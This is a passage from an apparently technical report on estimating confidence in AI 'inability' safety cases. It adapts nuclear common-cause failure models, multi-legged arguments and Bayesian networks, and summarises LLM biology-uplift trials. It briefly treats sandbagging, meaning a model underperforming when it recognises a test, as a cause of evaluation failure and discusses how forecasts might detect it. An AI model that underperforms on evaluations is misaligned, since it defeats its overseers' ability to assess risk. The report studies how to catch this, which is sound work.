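A bigger problem is that one β for the whole argument doesn't show which subclaims the common cause affects. In the earlier example, a wide margin could make up for poor elicitation, but the argument needed both of the other subclaims. Confidence in that argument was 0.802, assuming the subclaims were independent.

Now suppose β is 0.5. If the common cause affects all four subclaims, confidence rises to 0.855, because the two necessary subclaims now tend to fail together. If it affects only elicitation and margin, confidence falls to 0.768, because the backup often fails when it is needed. A reviewer who knew only that β was 0.5 couldn't tell whether the dependence had raised or lowered confidence.

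Real inability arguments have several such causes, and some, like a missing elicitation technique, affect elicitation and margin far more than the other subclaims. The multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models can represent causes that affect only some members of a group, but in their usual form they treat the members as interchangeable, so they would give elicitation and margin the same chance of failing together as coverage and margin.

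O'Connor and Mosleh propose a model that drops this symmetry. In their cooling system, pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a location, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. For each coupling factor, the analyst estimates what fraction of failures could spread through it and what fraction of those actually do. The analyst multiplies the two to get that factor's contribution, then, for each pair of pumps, adds up the contributions of only the factors they share.

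For pumps 1 and 2, maintenance contributes 0.35 × 0.03 and the environment contributes 0.50 × 0.0569, so about 3.9% of failures are shared. For pumps 1 and 3, the installation procedure contributes 0.15 × 0.007, or about 0.1%. A single average for the three pumps would hide this nearly fortyfold difference.

A reviewer could treat subclaims the same way, by asking which subclaims each coupling factor affects. The fractions would still be guesses, but a colleague could dispute the guess about the test set without revisiting the guess about the attacker.

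### Where the comparison with components fails

Engineers apply these models to groups of components that, according to the NRC, are usually similar in respects such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Subclaims aren't alike in this way. For example, a list of threats and a safety margin serve different purposes, need different evidence and can be wrong for different reasons.

Differences between subclaims don't make them independent. The IAEA generally regards fully diverse components as not susceptible to common-cause failure, but tells analysts to take care when diverse components contain identical parts. Subclaims often share a part, such as a description of the attacker or a set of test runs.

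The beta-factor model is also harder to apply when the doubts are unequal. For components with different failure rates, Rausand and Lundteigen describe replacing the rates with their geometric mean, but they warn that the results can be unrealistic if the rates are not of the same order of magnitude. Suppose a reviewer has a doubt of 0.02 about the scoring and 0.30 about elicitation. The geometric mean is about 0.077, so at a β of 1 the formula would give a joint confidence of 0.923. But joint confidence can't be higher than confidence in elicitation alone, which is 0.70.

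β also has a different meaning for subclaims, because it can't be a fraction of observed failures. A plant has many pumps, and each can fail again after a repair, so engineers can calculate what fraction of failures are shared. But the claim that testers brought out a particular model's best performance is either true or false, and it has no history of earlier failures to count.

β can still be a conditional probability, which is the other interpretation that Rausand and Lundteigen give. A reviewer could ask, "If elicitation turned out to be inadequate, how likely is it that the cause also made the other subclaims false?" Someone who knows how the tests were run may have a useful answer, but that answer is a judgement rather than a measurement, even if it is called β.

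Developers release models often, so one could in principle count false subclaims across many releases. The count would be hard to interpret, because releases that reuse methods and results are not independent trials. Many failures would also go unnoticed. A yearly test reveals a failed pump, but a false subclaim about elicitation may stay hidden until another team elicits stronger capabilities from the model.

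The nuclear industry has had a version of this problem. The IAEA describes a component that passed its tests but failed when the plant needed it, because of a design error that the tests had missed. One root cause was the failure to realise that the tests didn't adequately simulate real conditions. In an inability argument, that would be a failure of proxy validity.

Some dependence between subclaims doesn't fit the definition of a common-cause event. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* excludes cases where the state of one component causes the state of another, which analysts normally model explicitly. The same kind of dependence arises when a developer leaves harder threats untested because of a falsely low score on the easiest ones. A β would mix this dependence with shared causes, whereas a conditional chain can include it directly,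 as lower confidence in coverage when elicitation is poor.

### A model that names no cause

Engineers have criticised beta-factor models for not representing why components fail. O'Connor and Mosleh object that an analyst who learns the cause of a failure can't use it to update the estimated risk to the other components. The model also can't account for unusual designs that encourage or prevent shared failures, and it requires the ratio of shared to total failures to carry over from the systems that supplied the data to the one under study.

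The chance that a failure is shared can depend heavily on its cause. For motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues give an overall α₂ of 0.0107, compared with 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental ones. An analyst who knew that the environment had caused one pump to fail would therefore think the second pump more than three times as likely to have failed too as the overall figure suggests.

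Splitting the data by cause creates other problems. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the cause-based estimates were so uncertain that they should generally count as undetermined. The database allows only one cause per failure, although failures often have several, and some records disagree. For example, one common-cause event is recorded as a manufacturing error, but one of its component failures is recorded as ageing or wear. Reviewers should expect at least as much trouble with subclaims as trained analysts have with broken pumps, because failed subclaims leave less to inspect.

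When engineers understand a shared cause well, they can model it separately and leave it out of β. Wishart and colleagues recommend this for extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake. The α₂ for these failures is 0.219, about ten times the average. They argue that the failures aren't random, so analysts should model them as consequences of the debris. β then covers only the remaining causes.

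Stating identified causes as sideclaims and using β for unidentified ones suits inability arguments. In the earlier example, the developer had a 20% chance of picturing the wrong attacker, and stating that risk as a sideclaim lowered confidence from 0.656 to 0.525, or by 13 percentage points. Allowing for unidentified causes with a β of 0.1 would raise confidence only to about 0.543, or by about two points. β shouldn't include the risk of picturing the wrong attacker, because the sideclaim already covers it.

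### What a reviewer can still use

The formula works well for sensitivity tests, in which a reviewer varies β to see whether the decision changes. The IAEA recommends such tests for nuclear plants, with 0.2 as the worst case and zero as the best. Nobody has grounds for capping β at 0.2 for subclaims, so a reviewer should try the full range from zero to one.

Suppose a developer has 90% confidence in each of four necessary subclaims and needs 75% joint confidence in all four. It reaches the target only if β is at least about 0.4, well above any value in the table of engineering estimates. Because dependence raises joint confidence here, the developer would be relying on a high β that it couldn't demonstrate. It would do better to find more evidence for the individual subclaims.

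For a backup pair, the test works the other way. If elicitation and margin each have a doubt of 0.1, and the developer can accept a 2% chance that both fail, β must not exceed about 0.12. A β that low is hard to believe unless the margin is based on gains that other teams achieved with other methods.

The engineering checklists are also useful without the scores. Many of their questions are about shared features, and Rausand and Lundteigen list typical ones, including the same design, software, staff, procedures and environment. For subclaims, a reviewer would ask whether they share an attacker description, elicitation tools, evaluators, a stopping rule or a test environment. Each "yes" identifies something to investigate or change.

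The IAEA describes a more informative format, the cause-defence matrix. Its example for diesel generators lists failure mechanisms, such as dust on electrical contacts and water in the fuel, and rates each defence as strong, weak or absent. A version for inability arguments might look like this, with illustrative ratings:

| Cause of failure | New test tasks, same elicitation methods | Same tasks, second team with its own methods | Margin based on other teams' gains |
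|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the attacker | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Missing elicitation technique | None | Strong | Strong |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Strong | None | Weak |
| Model underperforms when it recognises a test | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The matrix shows that new tasks and a second team protect against different causes, and that none of these defences protects well against wrong assumptions about the attacker. The developer could not learn either of these things from a β of 0.1.

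Developers could also start collecting the evidence needed to estimate β. The IAEA tells analysts to record potential common-cause failures, where one component has failed and the same mechanism has begun to affect others. When a subclaim turns out to be false, a developer could check whether the same cause affects the other three and publish what it finds. Several developers would have to do this for years to estimate the fraction of shared failures reliably, but the descriptions of the causes would be useful from the first case.

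Until then, a developer that uses β in its safety case should label it as an assumption, not a measured property, and show the result at several values, including ones that weaken the argument. The IEC 61508 range for sensors and valves gives no evidence about whether an elicitation team and a set of hacking exercises share a blind spot, even though a value of 0.05 would look reasonable beside it.

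## How much confidence does a second, different argument add?

A developer that can't measure how often its subclaims fail together can still argue for the same conclusion in a second way. Similarly, a driver who doubts the fuel gauge can estimate the remaining fuel from the miles driven since the last fill. If the two estimates agree, the driver can be more confident than with the gauge alone. But neither estimate helps a driver who is wrong about the distance to the next petrol station.

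Safety engineers call each separate line of argument for a claim a "leg", and an argument with several legs "multi-legged". *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examined how much confidence a second leg adds. Engineers had used multi-legged arguments for years, but nobody had a formal theory of their benefit.

### Two-legged arguments in practice

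The UK defence standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55, describes an argument with two legs, one based on logical proof and the other on statistical testing. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, but it is of little use if the specification is wrong. Tests can reveal such an error, though they cover only a sample of inputs. In other two-legged arguments, a deliberately simple leg backs up a detailed main one, or separate teams of analysts assess the same evidence.

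The best-known example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose primary protection system relies on software. The system was originally required to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs it to act. One leg of the argument concerned the quality of the development process, and the other the finished product, which assessors tested and also examined without running it (static analysis).

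Even with both legs, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported the figure with enough confidence, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, explains that they could do this because a simpler, hardwired backup system turned out to deserve a figure ten times better than the one first claimed for it. Multiplied together, the two systems' figures still met the target of one failure in ten million demands, but multiplying them assumes that the systems fail independently. After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing under realistic conditions supported the figure of one in 1,000.

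The regulators at Sizewell B gained confidence by accepting a weaker claim, much as an AI developer does by keeping a wider safety margin. Bishop and colleagues show that a weaker claim gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but has no opinion about how often it fails if that claim is false. In the worst case, it would then fail every time, so the overall chance of failure on the next demand could be just over 1 in 100.

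In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) found a milder version of this effect when they asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three had serious doubts. The other nine were about 90% confident that the system would fail on fewer than one in 100 demands, but they allowed some chance that it was much worse, so their estimates implied an average failure probability of about one in 100. Similarly, a safety margin covers ordinary errors in measuring an AI model, but not the chance that the measurement is worthless.

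### Evidence and assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a leg as some evidence and some assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence. In their testing leg, the claim is that a program fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, and the evidence is 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the program failed on one in 1,000 demands on average, it would pass all 4,603 tests only 1% of the time (0.999 to the power 4,603). The tests therefore give 99% confidence in the claim, provided the test demands are independent of one another and representative of real use.

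If those assumptions are false, a cautious assessor treats the claim as false too. The doubt is then at most:

α × P(assumptions true) + P(assumptions false)

Here α is the doubt that remains when the assumptions hold. If α is 0.01 and the doubt about the assumptions is also 0.01, the total doubt is 0.0199, about twice α. Doubling the number of tests would cut α to 0.0001 but the total only to 0.0101, and no amount of testing could bring the total below 0.01. Adding more hacking exercises to a benchmark has the same limit, because it reduces statistical error without showing that the exercises resemble real attacks.

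A second leg can get past this limit if it relies on different assumptions. If two legs were independent and each gave 90% confidence alone, together they would give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider such independence unlikely in practice. In one of their examples, each leg has an α of 0.1 and a 10% chance that its assumptions are false, so either leg alone gives 81% confidence. The table shows the confidence from both legs together, on the conservative assumption that two sound legs are no better than one.

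| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as under independence) | 89.1% |
| 0.5% | 89.55% |
| 0% | 90% |

The 90% ceiling comes from the cautious treatment. If two sound arguments made the claim certain and their assumptions were independent, confidence in the claim would be 97.2%, though Bloomfield and Littlewood suspect this is too optimistic.

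Legs of different kinds can complement each other better. The 81% testing leg and a 90% proof leg together give 98.1% confidence if their assumptions are independent. But a single failure during testing would disprove the proof leg's claim that the program has no faults, leaving the developer with only the testing leg, which the failure would also weaken.

A shared assumption limits how much confidence additional arguments can add. Suppose each argument for a claim has an independent 10% chance of failing, and all of them also rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. If the claim fails whenever that assumption does, one argument gives 85.5% confidence, two give 94.1% and three give 94.9%, and adding more can't raise confidence above 95%.

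### Why separate efforts share mistakes

The best evidence on whether separate efforts fail independently comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system acts on a majority vote. The hope is that different teams will make different mistakes, so the majority will nearly always be right. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

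Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this can fail even if the teams never communicate. In their model, each input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen team will fail on it. For two programs written separately:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than independence would predict.

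For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a random tenth of these, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on 100 in a million, all of them hard. Two teams that separately list the ways to misuse an AI model could have the same problem, because some threats are hard for anyone to think of.

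Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. What is hard with one method may be easy with another, so the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty with A × average difficulty with B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance can be negative. If the 1% of inputs that are hard with method A are all easy with method B, and vice versa, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. A developer could aim for this by choosing a second argument that is strong where the first is weak.

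Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be easier for arguments than for programs, because people may understand the weaknesses of arguments better. But they expect that legs built on weaker assumptions would probably need more evidence. They also give a reason to expect positive dependence. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they may have misunderstood the system more generally, which also casts doubt on the specification behind the proof. Even physicists overestimated the accuracy of measured physical constants for more than a century, despite having rival laboratories.

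Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

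The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of these failures came from subtle mistakes that several students made separately. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

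Diversity still helped a lot. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority of three versions failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed on only about one, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming instead of the proper method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, says this method includes diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams. The critics also cited their own study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. Among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted,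 only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had isolated their programmers in the same way. They also objected that the flight-control study counted identical faults instead of joint failures, although different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The study's specification had dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. They added that a NASA-led experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had confirmed their result with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that experiment.

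Knight and Leveson have the stronger case in this dispute, partly because they claimed so little. They concluded only that independence did not hold for their program, and accepted that other programs might differ. Their program was short, and most of the students who wrote versions of it had little professional experience. A stricter process might well have removed many of the shared faults, but that would not show that the remaining failures were independent. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later studied the question with Cai and Vouk. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, they still called fault correlation "a debatable topic".

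### What if the legs are not diverse after all?

Bloomfield and Rushby combine diverse subclaims by multiplying their doubts. In their example, a developer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging instructions that a fault might reactivate. Testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, so the doubts are 5% and 10%. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%, which gives 99.5% confidence.

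The developer may not be sure that the two methods are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby add a sideclaim that the methods are adequately diverse and independent, and multiply the combined confidence from the two methods by the confidence in that sideclaim. If confidence in the sideclaim is 90%, the final figure is about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in it is low.

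But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing gave by itself. The developer has added a favourable static analysis and lost more than five percentage points because the analysis might overlap with the tests. Multiplying by 0.9 in effect treats the program as faulty whenever the two methods are not diverse, yet the tests would still be evidence in that case. Bloomfield and Rushby's own containment rule, for subclaims that overlap completely, would then give the higher of the two confidences, 95%. Falling back on that figure gives:

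0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

So the answer should be about 99%, as long as an overlap would not also reduce confidence in the tests. If an overlap reduced that confidence to 75%, for example, the answer would be about 97%.

The multiplication is correct when the sideclaim covers something both methods depend on, such as whether the right version of the program was examined. If there is a 10% chance that it was the wrong version, the two methods together do give 89.5% confidence. But testing alone would then give only 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the static analysis still adds four percentage points.

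A developer should therefore split the sideclaim into one about shared assumptions and one about independence, because doubt about a shared assumption lowers confidence in the whole result, while doubt about independence affects only how much the weaker leg adds. A second leg may still not help, because its result can change what an assessor believes about the first. Littlewood reports that, in a model representing both legs as a Bayesian network, adding a supportive leg sometimes lowered confidence.

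### Second legs for an inability claim

For an AI model, the first argument usually rests on a set of benchmark tests. Developers can base a second on at least four other kinds of evidence, each of which shares something different with the benchmarks: trials with human participants, comparison with weaker models already in use, forecasts from scaling, and records of real incidents.

A human-uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. It tests proxy validity because its task can be much closer to the real one than an exam question is. Ordinary users prompt the model instead of the testers, and they may get less out of it than a determined attacker would. The trial usually relies on the same assumptions about the attacker as the benchmarks, since the developer recruits novices only if it is worried about novices.

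A developer can instead argue that its new model is no more capable than one that people have used for months without serious harm. Poor elicitation distorts this comparison less than it distorts an absolute score, unless better elicitation would help the new model more than the old one. But the evidence that the two models are similar often comes from the same benchmarks as the absolute score.

Scaling forecasts predict what a new model should be able to do from the results of earlier models and often the computation used to train them. If the new model scores far below the forecast, testers have a reason to look for a broken test, poor elicitation or sandbagging. But the forecast can't reveal a fault that has affected every generation equally, because the earlier scores contain it too.

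Incident data come from real attackers who choose their own targets and methods, so they share the least with benchmarks, but they aren't available for the new model until after release. Even then, a lack of incidents might mean that safeguards worked, that nobody capable had tried, or that investigators never traced an attack to the model. If a developer searches its logs only for the threats on its own list, the new evidence still depends on its old threat-model assumptions.

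Suppose the benchmarks would give 90% confidence and an uplift trial 80%, with independent doubts, if the developer has the right attacker in mind. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, and the claim then fails, the results are:

| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks alone | 81% |
| Benchmarks and the trial | 88.2% |
| Benchmarks, the trial and another independent leg at 80% | 89.6% |
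| Benchmarks and the trial, with half the doubt about the attacker | 93.1% |

The first added argument is valuable, but another adds only 1.4 points. After that, the developer would gain much more from investigating who might misuse the model.

### When benchmarks and a laboratory trial disagreed

By 2025, biology benchmarks had suggested that language models could give expert-level help. The leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether models would help beginners as much in a real laboratory.

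The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless stand-ins to attempt five tasks that together modelled the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group had produced each result.

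Of the participants with AI models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, particularly growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight disadvantage and a substantial benefit.

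The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the usual 5% significance level, the result would be non-significant about 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. A non-significant result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling. Someone who had considered these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 60% confident that the models did not help.

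Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between the benchmarks and the laboratory. The first is that the benchmarks are a poor proxy for a novice's laboratory work. Experts write the benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Much laboratory skill is also physical, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The second is poor elicitation, meaning that participants did not get all the help the models could give. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not be enough.

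The trial also depended partly on the benchmarks, because Hong and colleagues used benchmark scores to choose the models. If those scores were a poor guide to practical usefulness, the researchers could have left out a more useful model. This probably matters little, since participants could use any of the leading models from three developers.

A second trial with novices agreed with the benchmarks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The trial is good evidence that novices can use a model's knowledge. But its tasks came from benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities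 Test, so it doesn't independently confirm that benchmark scores predict laboratory success.

The two trials used many of the same models, so the move from computer to laboratory probably explains much of the difference between their results. That supports the proxy validity explanation. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, which is evidence of poor elicitation.

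A developer could not simply use Hong and colleagues' result as a second argument for a current model. The models in the trial are more than a year older than those now on sale, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The trial also compared high benchmark scores with modest laboratory benefits, whereas an inability argument depends on low benchmark scores implying low real-world capability. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the laboratory tasks with current models and add a third group of novices helped by a skilled prompter. If that group did much better, poor elicitation would explain part of the gap, and the original trial would have underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

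## Can a Bayesian network capture the dependence, and can its numbers be trusted?

A Bayesian network can show how far confidence in the other subclaims should fall when one turns out to be false. A beta factor or a conditional chain does not show this, since it gives a reviewer one figure for the whole argument. The network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from each node to those that depend directly on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the nodes that point to it. When someone learns the value of one node, software updates the probabilities of the others using Bayes' theorem.

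In the picnic example, the network would have a node for the shared car, with arrows to Anna's arrival and Ben's. News that Ben isn't coming makes Anna's arrival less likely only because it suggests that the car has broken down, so it doesn't change the host's estimate for Anna if the host already knows about the breakdown. The two arrivals are conditionally independent, meaning they are independent once the state of the car is known.

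### A network for testing and proof

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a network for an argument with one leg based on testing and another on mathematical verification. Both legs support the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The network has six nodes:

| Node | What is uncertain | Parents |
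|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether it correctly describes what the system should do | None |
| System | How often it fails | Specification |
| Test oracle | Whether it correctly judges each test output | Specification |
| Test result | Whether any failures appeared | System, test oracle |
| Verification result | Whether the system passed a check against its specification | System, specification |
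| Acceptance | Whether the assessor accepts the claim | Test result, verification result |

The missing arrows matter too. There is none between the oracle and the system, because Littlewood and Wright assume that only the specification connects them. An engineer who misunderstands the system's purpose may write a bad specification, which leads to both a bad system and a bad oracle. For an assessor who already knows whether the specification is correct, the quality of the oracle is no guide to the quality of the system. With Z for the specification, S for the system, O for the oracle, T for the test result, V for the verification result and C for acceptance, the probability of any combination of values is:

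P(Z) × P(S given Z) × P(O given Z) × P(T given S and O) × P(V given S and Z) × P(C given T and V)

This conditional independence disappears once the test result is known. If the tests found no failures, either the system is good or the oracle missed its faults, so learning that the oracle is bad should lower confidence in the system. Similarly, a low score on a dangerous-capability test could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that elicitation failed to reveal it.

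Littlewood and Wright fill in the probability tables cautiously, assuming that every system passes testing if the oracle is wrong and passes verification if the specification is wrong. If the oracle is correct, a system that fails on a fraction *s* of demands passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Verification against a correct specification occasionally rejects a perfect system or accepts an imperfect one.

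Twelve numbers then describe an expert's beliefs. Most analysts enter one set of numbers into software and read off the answer, but Littlewood and Wright derived a formula for the remaining doubt, which let them see which beliefs mattered. The relation between doubt about the specification and doubt about the oracle mattered a great deal. In one calculation, the expert is 80% confident in the specification, the system passes 4,602 tests, and verification succeeds. The remaining doubt would be 0.02% if a wrong specification always came with a correct oracle, and 9.8% if it always came with a wrong one.

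In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging result, a second leg cut doubt from 12% to 4.5%, in an example they call reasonably plausible. But the expert in that example oddly believes that the oracle is more likely to be wrong if the specification is right (62%) than if the specification is wrong (29%). The two doubts are therefore negatively correlated, although the accompanying text gives their covariance as positive. Littlewood and Wright themselves expect such doubts to be positively correlated.

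The table shows how much this matters. In the last column, 6.2% and 4.5% are published results, and the other two figures come from applying the same formula to different beliefs.

| Confidence in specification and oracle | Relation between the doubts | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | Independent | 12% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
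| 80% and 80% | Positive | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 65% and 50% | Negative | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 65% and 50% | Positive, equally strong | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

When doubts about the two legs are positively correlated, the second leg removes only about a sixth to a quarter of the doubt left by the better leg. A developer that quoted the 4.5% figure as typical would be assuming a kind of dependence it has no reason to expect.

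### How a supportive second leg can lower confidence

In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. But with both results, the expert is only 96.7% confident, so adding successful verification to successful testing makes the expert's doubt almost 90 times as large.

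The reason is easier to see with a million equally likely scenarios, in which "unsafe" means that the system fails on more than one in 1,000 demands. The published probabilities imply roughly these numbers:

| Evidence | Scenarios that remain | Unsafe scenarios that remain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 80% |
| Verification | 8,840 | 300 | 96.6% |
| Testing | 782,000 | 290 | 99.96% |
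| Both | 8,820 | 290 | 96.7% |

1. At the start, the specification is wrong in only about 340 scenarios. The oracle is wrong in nearly all of those as well.
2. Testing rules out almost every unsafe scenario in which the oracle works. In nearly all of the 290 unsafe scenarios that remain, both the oracle and the specification are wrong.
3. Verification against a correct specification is extremely strict, because it looks for any fault at all. Most of the safe systems have some minor fault and would fail it. Learning that the system passed therefore rules out about 99% of the safe scenarios.
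4. A wrong specification accepts every system, so verification rules out none of the 290 unsafe scenarios. They now make up 3.3% of the total instead of 0.04%.

Verification is helpful without the tests because it removes nearly all of the 200,000 unsafe scenarios, but hardly any of those are left to remove after the tests.

Littlewood and Wright emphasise an earlier step, in which clean tests slightly raise doubt about the oracle and so raise doubt about the specification from 0.034% to 0.042%. This weakens the verification leg, but in their own figures doubt about the specification rises much more, to 3.7%, when verification then succeeds. Success raises doubt because a pass is over 100 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one.

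They do not claim that this happens when real experts judge real systems. Some of the beliefs in the example look unrealistic, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct before any evidence. The cautious assumption that a wrong specification accepts everything may also exaggerate the effect. They looked for an opposite case, in which clean tests lower confidence after a successful verification, and did not find one.

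Clean tests can still lower confidence when they are the only evidence. In a further example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. This can't happen if the claim is that the system is perfect. A perfect system always passes, so:

P(perfect given a pass) = P(perfect) ÷ P(pass)

The result can't be lower than P(perfect), because P(pass) is at most one. Inability arguments rarely have this lower bound, because developers usually claim that a model's ability is below a threshold, not that the model has no ability at all.

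A few assumptions are enough to produce a similar reversal for an AI model. Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident that a model is incapable of serious hacking and thinks there is a 2% chance that the test software is broken and records every answer as a failure. The model scores low on a set of hard exercises. A capable model would score low only if the software were broken, so the reviewer's confidence rises to 99%. The model then scores zero on a set of easy exercises using the same software. If the software works, an incapable model would normally solve a few of these and has only a 1% chance of scoring zero, while a capable model would never score zero.

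The zero alone would have raised confidence from 70% to 78%. Added to the low score, it lowers confidence from 99% to 78%, because broken software is then the most likely explanation for both results. The zero is therefore a reason to check the software, though a developer might well present it as further proof of weakness.

### A network for the four subclaims

The earlier example of a wrong picture of the attacker is a small Bayesian network. The picture is the only parent, with arrows to four subclaims, which are threat-model coverage, proxy validity, elicitation adequacy and sufficient margin. The picture is wrong with probability 0.2. Each subclaim is true with probability 0.9 if the picture is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so confidence in each is 0.78.

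These tables need nine numbers, one for the picture and two for each of the four subclaims. Without assuming any independence, an expert would need 31 numbers to describe the same five true-or-false quantities. Using only nine assumes that the picture is the only thing the subclaims share.

The network gives the joint confidence of 0.527 calculated earlier, but it can also answer a question that this figure can't. Suppose another team gets a much higher score from the model, which shows that the original elicitation was inadequate. The reviewer can update in two steps:

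1. Inadequate elicitation had a probability of 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, with a wrong picture and 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, with a right one. The probability that the picture is wrong is now 0.14 ÷ 0.22, or 0.64.
2. Confidence in each other subclaim is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3, or 0.52.

Learning that elicitation was inadequate lowers confidence in each of coverage, proxies and margin from 0.78 to 0.52, without any direct evidence about them. A developer that responded only by repeating the elicitation would not resolve the added doubt about the other three. If a second subclaim also proved false, confidence in each of the remaining two would drop to 0.35. Learning that elicitation was adequate has a smaller effect, raising confidence in each of the others from 0.78 to 0.85.

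The cause of the failure also matters. If the reviewer establishes that the developer's picture of the attacker was right, the probabilities of the other subclaims rise to 0.9, even though elicitation failed. If the reviewer instead finds a software fault that would have ruined the elicitation whatever the developer believed about attackers, the failure is no evidence about the picture, so the probabilities return to 0.78, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

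A network can also represent causes that affect only some of the subclaims, which a single beta factor can't. Suppose there is a separate 20% chance that the testers don't know about an important elicitation technique. This node has arrows only to elicitation and margin, each of which is true with probability 0.3 if either cause is present and 0.9 if neither is. The probabilities become:

| What the reviewer knows | Coverage | Proxy validity | Margin |
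|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Elicitation was inadequate | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Elicitation was inadequate, but the picture of the attacker was right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Elicitation was inadequate, and the picture of the attacker was wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

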